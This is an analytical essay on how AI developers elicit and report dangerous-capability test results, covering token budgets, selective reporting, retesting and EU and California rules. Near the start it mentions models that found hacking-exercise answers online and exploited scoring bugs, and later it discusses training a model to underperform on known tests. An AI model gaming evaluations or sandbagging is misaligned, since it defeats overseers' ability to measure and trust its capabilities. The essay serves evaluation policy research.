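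Faults can also push scores up, as Kirgis and colleagues document. Some models found the answers to hacking exercises in online blogs, and others exploited bugs in the scoring. A developer that wanted low scores could look harder for faults that raise scores than for faults that lower them, without having to sabotage its tests. The corrections a developer makes are therefore some evidence of its motives.

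In the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI made corrections in both directions. It warned that contamination might have inflated Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark of known software flaws. It also replaced the grading method on another hacking benchmark because the original capped scores. On biology questions, it counted refusals as correct answers to get a cautious upper estimate. This raised one score from 63% to 90%, above the 80% line OpenAI uses as a sign of high capability. A company quietly keeping its danger scores down would have had no reason to count refusals this way.

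### Habit, deadlines and hazardous details

The habit of testing with small token budgets was reasonable until late 2025. AISI found that models released from then on made good use of much larger budgets. Some delay in adjusting is understandable, because testers like to keep their methods fixed to compare each model with the last. By the autumn of 2026, though, AISI's results had been public for about six months, and a large developer almost certainly knew about them.

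Release schedules are often tight. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the timetable for one outside assessment. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, received access to the model on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI supplied updated versions on November 6, SecureBio delivered its final report on November 13, and OpenAI released the model on November 17. The eighteen days between access and the final report were too short for most laboratory studies with human participants. They were still long enough for SecureBio to report that an early version rarely refused requests about evading the screening of DNA orders, and for OpenAI to supply one that always refused them.

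AISI had similar trouble with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says AISI had limited time and could not complete its tests of how easy the model is to monitor when acting as an agent. Deadlines are a much weaker excuse for a small token budget, since even OpenAI's longest reported test ran for less than two days. In that test, Astra spent 29 hours breaking into a web browser and another 12 adapting the attack to the official version.

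Some details of dangerous-capability tests would help attackers. OpenAI withheld the name of the browser, the detailed configuration and the mechanics of the exploit because the affected systems might still be vulnerable. It also kept its biological attack scenarios private, except from selected outsiders. Despite these risks, OpenAI did report the effort behind the test by publishing the hours, the software that ran the model and the number of assistant models Astra could use.

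A developer may also skip further elicitation because the result would not affect any decision. OpenAI already treats Astra as having High biological capability, so more elicitation on the tests for that level could not change the safeguards. The omission matters only for the next level up, where OpenAI still claims that Astra lacks the capability.

### Reasons to leave the strong pass out

A developer would save money and keep customers if testing less let it avoid the restrictions that follow when a model crosses a risk threshold. After deciding that Astra might reach the Critical level for hacking, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet its new safeguards and restricted early use of the model by its own staff. It also monitors all external use of the model with tools, at what it calls significant computing cost. Anthropic released its June 2026 model in two forms. Claude Fable 5,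 for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, which lacks the relevant safeguards, went only to a small number of trusted partners.

A high score on a hacking test, however, also attracts customers. OpenAI opened its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, by calling the model state of the art in cybersecurity, among other fields, and citing its 100% score on ExploitBench. The safety report also includes this score. A month earlier, when Astra was unreleased and few outsiders could have tested it, OpenAI had announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities", one day after reaching that conclusion. The commercial reward may have made it easier for OpenAI to be candid, so this disclosure is not a reliable guide to how the company would treat a capability that nobody wants to buy.

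The case for selection is stronger where companies leave whole versions of a model untested. In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* (2025), Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, argued for testing versions specially trained in a dangerous skill, such as designing new biological weapons, to show how far someone could push the model. Only OpenAI had committed to doing this, and Adler found limited evidence in its public reports that it was. Training a special version takes time and money, but cost is a much weaker excuse when a company already has specialised versions for internal use. A commenter on the article noted that companies sometimes do, and don't seem to test those either.

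The same discussion contains evidence for neglect. One commenter was on a team that helped start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, and had warned colleagues that the tests would be "worse than useless" without such training. The colleagues agreed that the training would come eventually and used weaker methods in the meantime. Almost three years later, it was still not normal practice. The published record looks the same whether people put off a difficult job or would rather not know the answer.

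OpenAI has since published more about specialised models. The *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for the life sciences and has sections on biological weapons, hacking and AI research. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page also lists a system card for another model, GPT-6 Cyber. But these models are commercial products, not versions trained to be as dangerous as possible, so the documents only partly answer Adler's criticism.

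For some Critical-level biology tests, OpenAI also ran a version of Astra that does not refuse dangerous requests. On predicting how mutations affect a protein, this version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40, against a threshold of 0.60. On predicting which coronaviruses can enter which animals' cells, this version scored 0.45 and the ordinary one 0.42, against a threshold of 0.75. Refusals therefore did not cause the low scores. Training the model on the skill being tested might still raise them, and Adler wanted companies to do this.

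### Advertised benchmarks and safety tests in the same release

A company that tested weakly on purpose would probably put less effort into its safety tests than into the benchmarks it advertises. System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, allow a partial comparison. The table shows what OpenAI says in the text of the GPT-6 Astra card about the effort behind some of its safety tests. "Self-improvement" is OpenAI's name for the ability to do AI research.

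| Test | Attempts | Limits | Tools | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (hacking) | 5, combined | Not stated | Standard debugging tools | 100% |
| SRE-Bench (hacking) | 1, and best of 4 | Not stated | Not stated | 99.2% with 4 attempts |
| Attack on a real browser (hacking) | Not stated | Ran for 29 hours, then 12 | Web access, up to 64 assistant models | Succeeded |
| Four Critical-level tests (biology) | Not stated | Not stated | Listed for two of the four | Below threshold on all four |
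| PostTrainBench Lite (self-improvement) | Not stated | 5 hours, cut from 10 | One high-end chip, internet access | No score in the text |
| MLE-Bench Revised (self-improvement) | Up to 3 submissions | Not stated | Computing resources | No score in the text |
| Debugging of research (self-improvement) | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | 78%, below threshold |

OpenAI clearly put the most effort into testing hacking, and may have drawn more hacking ability out of Astra than the outside testers did. Irregular tested the model without public internet access and saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's staff saw Astra break into a hardened browser and an operating system. The targets were different, so the results aren't directly comparable, but concealment would produce the opposite pattern.

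The self-improvement evaluations are more suspicious. OpenAI concluded that Astra was below its High threshold in this area, and it halved the time allowed on one of the tests. For MLE-Bench Revised, a set of data-science competitions, OpenAI used extra software that applies more computing power to generate a range of good solutions. It then ranked solutions produced without that software against them. OpenAI therefore had a stronger elicitation method but did not use it for the solutions it scored. This is the closest the card comes to omitting a strongly elicited test.

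Outsiders would also find these results hard to check. The debugging test uses 41 faults from OpenAI's own research experiments, and another test uses the company's hardware. The text doesn't include the threshold that 78% fell below, so a reader can't judge the margin.

All of this could have innocent explanations. OpenAI disclosed the shorter time limit and the missing software. Halving the time makes it cheaper to run twelve combinations of models and tasks, and comparison with strong solutions sets a high standard. The long runs on hacking may have followed early success, since there is little reason to run a model for 29 hours on a task that looks hopeless.

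OpenAI's next major report is some evidence for these readings. In November 2026 it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached the High threshold for self-improvement, the first of its externally released models to do so, while the related GPT-6.2 Sol had not. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, credited the company with "admitting this rather than dodging". OpenAI was therefore willing to publish an unwelcome result in this area too. The announcement does not show whether the September model would have reached the threshold with better elicitation, because its successor may be more capable.

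Less information is available about the effort behind the advertised scores. OpenAI's announcement opens with scores of 98% on a set of hard mathematics problems and 99.9% on a reasoning benchmark, without giving the attempts or budgets alongside them. It does give a time for one computer-use test, on which Astra scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, far less than the five hours it had on PostTrainBench Lite. The tasks are too different to infer much about effort from these times, but the times give no sign that OpenAI generally saves its longest runs for advertising.

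Anthropic advertises its models at high-effort settings. According to the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), the standard coding scores in the Claude Fable 5 card are averages over five trials at maximum effort. Fable 5's score on one hard coding benchmark rose from about 11.5% at low effort to 30.9% at maximum.

Even if Anthropic used these settings for safety tests, it could miss a dangerous capability. An average over five trials shows how often the model succeeds, but an attacker may need only one success. OpenAI's method on ExploitBench gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds, so it is better suited to measuring danger. Equal effort on advertised and safety tests is some evidence of good faith, but it doesn't make the safety tests adequate.

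Anthropic does not claim that its best models are harmless in hacking. Its September 2026 card describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it has released, and Anthropic reports results for Mythos on several of the public benchmarks that OpenAI also uses. Anthropic argued that the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 was much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, and gave it lighter safeguards. This comparison is sound if weak elicitation holds both models back equally, but it would be misleading if the smaller model had more to gain from a larger budget, and models differ widely in how much they gain.

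Anthropic can't easily argue that long runs are impractical, because *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises that the models turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a computer-checkable form in 30 hours. But this isn't evidence that Anthropic's tests for biological weapons or AI research got less effort, because it doesn't show how long those tests ran.

For Google, the evidence covers only older models. According to a passage from the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card, reproduced by the policy-analysis site ConductAtlas, the model had reached Google's alert threshold for hacking but not the critical threshold above it. In a November 2025 report on the preceding model, Google DeepMind said it assesses how far a model could reduce the cost of serious attacks. A model between the two thresholds has used up the margin Google built in as a warning, so passing a strong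 test would be especially informative. Google's statement of the result doesn't give the budget, number of attempts or tools, which makes the result hard to rely on. But this omission can't show whether Google tried harder on the benchmarks it advertises.

### Which explanation fits where

Concealment explains weak evaluations least well in hacking, at least for OpenAI and Anthropic. Both have announced dangerous capabilities in their own models, and both can profit from those capabilities. The earlier calculation assumed that developers with dangerous models never published results from the stronger test, so a weak-only report raised the chance of danger from 20% to 56%. If instead seven in ten of them ran that test and announced the results, three of the ten dangerous models that scored low on the weak test would still have weak-only reports, alongside eight safe models. The chance of danger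 would then be 3 in 11, or about 27%. A company's weak reports are therefore less alarming if it announces bad results, although in this example they still slightly raise the chance of danger.

In biology, good reasons explain much of what is missing. Trials with human participants are slow, some details would be hazardous to publish, and OpenAI's models have already crossed the lower threshold. SecureBio also received a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards, which made it harder for OpenAI to hide a result. These reasons don't explain why the budgets and numbers of attempts are missing for the Critical-level tests. One score on those tests was 0.528, fairly close to the threshold of 0.600. The omissions look more like careless reporting than concealment, though the published record can't exclude either.

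Selection is most plausible in evaluations of AI research ability. Outsiders can't easily repeat the tests, the 2025 results at Anthropic and DeepMind both understated what their models could do, and OpenAI used less than its full elicitation on tests that supported a favourable conclusion. Still, DeepMind corrected its figure, and OpenAI reported crossing the threshold two and a half months later. A mild tendency to stop testing once the answer is convenient would explain all of this without anyone hiding a result.

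Some companies barely tested at all. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had offered one vague sentence about weapons risks for Llama 3.1, and that DeepSeek had reported no safety evaluation for R1. It also found that, among the companies that did more, OpenAI had reported tests of o1 both with and without safety measures, Anthropic had reported tests only without them, and Google only with them. These practices may have changed since. But if a company never runs strong tests, the lack of them in its latest report is almost no evidence about the latest model.

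The evidence covers only a few companies and releases, and critics or the companies themselves revealed most of the cases. None involves a developer that ran a strong pass, saw a dangerous result and published only the weak one. The cases therefore give no reason to think that more than 56% of developers are selective, the threshold above which a weak-only report becomes evidence against safety. They can't rule out a higher share either, because a developer that successfully hid such a result would leave no public trace.

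## Reporting rules that would make a low score informative

In most of the cases above, readers couldn't tell concealment from neglect because the developers hadn't published their token budgets, number of attempts or thresholds. Reporting rules could require developers to publish this information. Each rule below fixes one weakness in the inference from a low score to a safe model, but developers could still comply with each one without telling readers much.

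### Budgets, attempts and tools

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a reporting standard for tests related to chemical and biological weapons, after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies and elsewhere. They expect it to extend fairly easily to tests of hacking and AI research. A report earns minimum credit for elicitation if it describes how the testers prompted the model, whether they sampled several answers, and which tools and scaffold they provided. For full credit, it must also give resource limits, such as the maximum number of tokens, and describe the data used for any further training. Other criteria cover the number of runs, the exact version of the model and the safeguards active during the test.

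These details help a reader estimate *q*, the chance that the weak test misses a dangerous capability. A score of 5% on hacking exercises is almost no help on its own. Without such details, as Gringras and Salahshoor put it, a claim about a model's capabilities is "really just a claim about a testing configuration". If the developer adds that each attempt had 2 million tokens and that the model refused nothing, readers can check AISI's results to see how much similar models gained from larger token budgets.

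The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a developer could earn full credit for accurately describing a hopeless test, though readers would at least know it was hopeless. Unreported attempts are a more serious problem, because a developer can describe its lowest-scoring run accurately and leave out the rest. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of government institutes called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, therefore advises evaluators to record which settings they tried, which they discarded and why. A reporting rule would have to cover the discarded settings too. The guidance is for outside evaluators, and it formally excludes tests in which a model works through many steps with tools, as most hacking tests do, although it notes that many of its practices apply to them.

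The same guidance includes a safeguard from AISI's elicitation protocol. Testers who adjust their prompts until the model does well on some questions learn little about how it would do on others, so the protocol divides the test into three separate parts. Testers explore with two to five items, tune their prompts and settings on roughly 70 to 80% of the items, and calculate the reported score only from the remaining 20 to 30%. The International Network calls these percentages a rule of thumb.

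Holding back tasks makes the final score on a small test much less reliable. If AISI held back a quarter of its 71 capture-the-flag tasks, the final score would be based on about 18. A model able to solve 20% of such tasks would have about a 10% chance of solving no more than one of the 18, and so of scoring below 6%. Overfitting is also less worrying here than an error that lowers the score, since it makes a model look more capable than it is. A tester with few tasks might reasonably report the score on all of them and warn that it is probably too high.

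Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) gives recommendations for designing, running and reporting evaluations, but they concern behaviour more than capability. It defines a "safety eval" as a test of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm. A refusal is a good result on such a test, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the task, which is what a capability test is meant to find out. Anthropic's warning that a safety claim "is only as sound as the eval behind it" applies to both kinds of test, but a developer could follow good advice on testing behaviour and still have no support for a claim that its model lacks a capability.

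### Scores at several budgets

A developer can publish its test settings and still run the weak test without the strong pass. A rule requiring scores at, say, 2, 10 and 50 million tokens would prevent this. Readers would then not need to guess how often developers with dangerous models leave out the strong pass. AISI now tests leading models at several budgets so that it can tell whether a low score reflects low capability or too little computing power.

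Reporting the lower points on the curve takes almost no extra work, because evaluators can check the log of a 50-million-token run to see whether the model had succeeded by 2 million or 10 million tokens. If the model is told its token budget, it may begin a long run differently, so the result at 2 million tokens may not exactly match that of a separate 2-million-token test.

McCaslin and colleagues propose a milder rule, under which a developer must either report results under other important test conditions, such as different tools or safeguards, or state that it ran no such tests. Developers could then no longer leave out these results without comment, and making a false statement is riskier for them than omitting information.

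A curve can still mislead if the developer chooses where it ends. No model finished The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, so a curve of completion rates at 1, 5 and 10 million tokens would be flat at zero, and a reader could mistake that for a plateau.

### Minimum informative budgets

A minimum budget for each test would stop developers from ending the curve too soon. AISI is working to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computing power still lets a model solve harder tasks. It has not yet published figures that a rule could use.

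AISI's data do suggest how to estimate one. The fewest tokens with which any model has solved a task rise with the time the task would take a skilled person, following a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1

A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a week of work billions. If a one-hour task takes 2 million tokens, and token use grows with task length raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, a 20-hour task would take between about 16 million and 40 million. The Last Ones required 30 million, which is within this range. A test of 20-hour attacks with a 2-million-token limit would therefore be uninformative, and a developer could have known this before running it.

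The estimate is rough, because AISI found considerable variation around the trend. AISI has also tested the trend only on hacking and software tasks, so it gives no basis for a minimum budget in biology. A minimum for hacking would need regular revision, since a budget that is adequate for this year's models may be too small for next year's. AISI estimates that, for models released over the past year, the length of task the best models can complete has grown about 60% faster at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

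Checking that a model's reach has stopped rising has the same weakness as checking for a flat curve, because reach can stay at zero until the budget passes some critical size. The safest rule would require testers to show that a model known to be capable succeeds within the proposed budget. If no model has yet completed the task, testers can't show this, and the developer should report the result as a failure at a stated budget, not as evidence of inability.

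### Fixing the stopping rule and the conclusion in advance

A developer that watches its results as they come in can stop testing when the score suits it. In the running example, the model would score about 16% with 8 million tokens and 21% with 16 million. A developer with a 20% threshold could stop at 8 million, four times the budget of the original test, and truthfully report that the model was below the threshold. The larger budget would look like extra care, even though doubling it again would have put the model over the threshold.

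A low score would be more informative if the developer set the stopping rule before testing. For example, it could commit to doubling the budget until the last doubling adds less than one point to the score, or until the cost per success exceeds what a realistic attacker could spend. The developer could still stop early after a high score, since further testing can't undo a success, but not because the score is low.

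The developer should also state which result would change its conclusion. Under the standard from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer should report what results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, what would falsify its conclusions, and whether it registered these conditions beforehand. Readers learn nothing from a safety claim that the developer would make whatever the score. If the developer committed to withdrawing the claim if the model scores 20% at any budget up to 50 million tokens, outsiders would also know exactly which test to run.

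This helps only if someone other than the developer holds a dated copy of the plan. The developer can also set a threshold so high that no model would reach it, or describe it too vaguely for anyone to tell whether a model has reached it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows how this can happen even with a serious developer and a well-informed reviewer. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

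Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks companies give outsiders little to verify, because they don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, for which the science is at an early stage. A success rate at a stated budget is much easier to check, so her objection applies less to the tests discussed here than to the step from the success rate to a claim of safety. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a commentary on the company's policy, objects that if a developer need only make a "strong argument", the developer presumably decides whether its own argument is strong. It concedes that the alternative may be to give a government an arbitrary veto over new models. A numerical condition fixed in advance leaves less to the judgement of either the developer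 or the government.

A plan can also become outdated between registration and testing, for example if a better scaffold appears. Developers should be free to depart from the plan if they publish the change and the reason. A change that weakens the test would then need a good explanation.

### Retesting by outsiders

None of these rules helps if a developer invents its figures or quietly omits a bad result, so someone else has to be able to run the test. Suppose a developer gains 100 by hiding a dangerous capability. If an outside retest finds it, the developer loses that gain and pays a penalty of 400. If *p* is the chance of a retest, and a retest always finds the capability, hiding it yields on average

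(1 − *p*) × 100 − *p* × 400 = 100 − 500*p*

If a retest always finds a hidden capability, hiding it stops being worthwhile once *p*, the probability of a retest, exceeds 20%. But outsiders can under-elicit a model too. If a retest finds the capability only with probability *d*, the product *p* × *d* must exceed 20% to deter hiding.

| Chance that a retest finds the capability | Chance of a retest needed to deter hiding |
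|---|---|
| 100% | more than 20% |
| 90% | more than 22% |
| 40% | more than 50% |
| 10% | hiding always pays |

The 90% and 40% rows match the strong pass and the weak test in the earlier example of compulsory publication. In the bottom row, the developer would expect to gain 50 even if a retest were certain. A regulator that repeats the developer's weak test may therefore achieve very little, however often it retests.

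The penalty should depend on how far the retested score exceeds the reported one, not on proof that the developer knew of the gap. If proof were required, a developer could avoid the penalty by never running the strong pass, just as a duty to publish results can discourage testing.

A regulator with few staff can deter hiding better by concentrating its retests on developers that don't publish a full curve. Suppose it can retest 10 of 100 models a year, each from a different developer. If it picks them at random, each developer faces a 10% chance of being retested, which is too low to deter hiding. If 60 developers publish a full curve up to 50 million tokens and the regulator uses nine retests on the other 40, each of those 40 faces a 22.5% chance. With one retest left for the 60 that published, each faces a 1 in 60 chance, so the penalty for a false figure would have to exceed 5,900 to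 deter them from inventing their curves.

Outsiders need enough access to do better than the developer did. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, divide access into three parts:

- *Model access* ranges from sending the model questions and reading its answers to inspecting its internal workings and retraining it.
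- *Information* includes the developer's own test results, its training data and details of its safeguards.
- *Time* ranges from no access before release to more than 20 working days. AISI and Apollo Research, another outside tester, each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A retest with a larger token budget needs little of this. Evaluators can run it by sending the model questions, if they have a version that doesn't refuse and the developer lifts its usual rate limits. They need deeper access to find out what further training would reveal. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that deeper access increases the risk of leaks and takes up developers' staff time, but think companies can probably manage both with methods other industries already use.

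In the autumn of 2026 several companies promised outside evaluators much more access. Anthropic reports in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's, and that METR will publish its assessments. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on November 16, but Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access its chief executive had pledged.

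Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) discusses how to ensure that evaluators' access produces useful results. Access adds nothing to a reader's knowledge of a model until the evaluator runs a test and reports what happened. Two METR reviews of Anthropic's August risk report drew on different evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. METR also had extensive non-public data for its later review of automated AI research, in which it partly disagreed with Anthropic about the early-warning threshold.

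The terms of publication matter as much as access. Anthropic could veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But a veto recreates the problem of selective disclosure, because readers see only the reviews that the developer lets through. For the later review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers that there were redactions and whether any finding depended on the missing passages.

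Embedded evaluators may also spend their time on other questions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment with detailed reports at least every quarter, and proposes starting with the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on them, and the model's alignment. These are sensible priorities for risks inside a company, but none is a capability test. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a model's final version come too late for dangers that arise during development. That supports earlier access, but outsiders should still retest the final version, because that is the version attackers will use.

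Government testers may not be independent or well equipped either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports concerns about the independence of the American government's AI testing centre, after a White House office asked the centre's officials to report to it informally. In Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, a founder of the federal AI safety effort recalls that its evaluation team had neither the funding nor the access to work inside the leading companies.

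### What the law and company policies require

The European Union has the most demanding rules on elicitation. Developers of general-purpose models can show that they comply with its AI Act by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Appendix 3 of the code's safety and security chapter commits signatories to elicitation that is at least state of the art, for instance by adjusting computing power, scaffolds and tools or by training the model further. Their effort must at least match what people likely to misuse the model could realistically manage. The 2-million-token test in the running example would fail this standard, as it failed the Frontier Model Forum's similar one.

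The code sets no token budget, so a developer and a regulator could disagree about what counts as state of the art. Charnock and colleagues point out that it also doesn't define the "appropriate" access it promises outside evaluators. Signatories send their full reports on each model to the European Commission's AI Office, while the public may see only a summary. The code can therefore give the regulator, but not other readers, good reason to believe a low score.

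The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026) lists the Commission's powers to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, and mentions a new confidential channel for whistleblowers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market.

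These powers resemble those in the worked example, with a restriction removing the gain and the fine serving as the penalty. For a large company, a fine of 3% of turnover is at least four times the gain only if the gain is no more than 0.75% of turnover. If hiding a capability were worth 3% of turnover, the chance of a successful retest would have to exceed 50% to deter this. That seems a lot to expect of an evaluation unit with 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

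California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. The law doesn't prescribe a level of elicitation. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is unclear. If hiding a capability were worth $100 million, a single $1 million fine would deter a developer only if discovery were about 99% certain, even if discovery also wiped out the gain. The developer would probably worry more about losing customers and damaging its reputation than about the fine.

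SB 53 holds companies to their own frameworks, so the wording of those frameworks matters. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. The median was 17% for risk analysis and evaluation, which includes setting measurable thresholds. Most of the companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important actions, which makes it hard to show that a company has broken a commitment.

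These scores measure written commitments, not practice, and they are based on the standards of industries with decades of experience, which are high for a new industry. Several companies have since revised their frameworks. But a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so more specific commitments are possible. On elicitation, OpenAI's framework comes closest to the European standard because its aim is to approximate what an adversary could extract from the model. It is harder to hold Google to its commitment to "appropriate" scaffolding and computing power.

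### What the rules would cost

For a large developer, tokens are a minor expense at AISI's average price, but the cost rises with the length of the task. AISI cites a test in which a recent model used up to a billion tokens to rebuild existing software. A run of that size would cost about $200 at the same price per token, so running 71 such tasks five times each would cost $71,000. A small company or a university group might struggle to pay that. The International Network leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice and what evaluators with little money should do first.

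It is probably fairest to base the duty on the model, and to exempt models that are clearly weaker than well-tested older ones. A small company with one of the most capable models in the world should not be exempt, because the company's size doesn't make the model less dangerous. Reporting a budget and the number of attempts takes almost no effort in either case.

Some details would help attackers, such as the prompts that get past a model's safeguards. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers leave these out of the public report, give them to an independent body such as a government institute, and include a statement from that body in the report. Readers then have to trust the body's competence and independence. A developer that withholds a token budget or a success rate as hazardous should explain how publishing it could cause harm.

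Any reporting rule also gives developers a target to optimize for. Gasser et al. (2026), in *AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that as AI companies learn what evaluators look for, their models become tailored to the test. This raises scores on most benchmarks, but a developer claiming that its model lacks a skill wants a low score. It could train the model to do badly on a known set of hacking exercises while leaving the underlying skill intact. McCaslin and colleagues give the similar example of Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests of its diesel cars. Evaluators can make this harder by keeping some tasks secret and by retraining the model to see whether a missing skill returns.

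If a rule sets a fixed minimum budget of 50 million tokens, many developers will stop at exactly 50 million, even when the score is still rising and tokens have become much cheaper. Requiring developers to match what likely attackers could afford would keep up with falling prices, but it leaves more room for argument. A regulator could combine the two by setting a minimum budget that it revises every few months, and by requiring developers to continue beyond it while the score is rising and realistic attackers could still afford to double the budget again.
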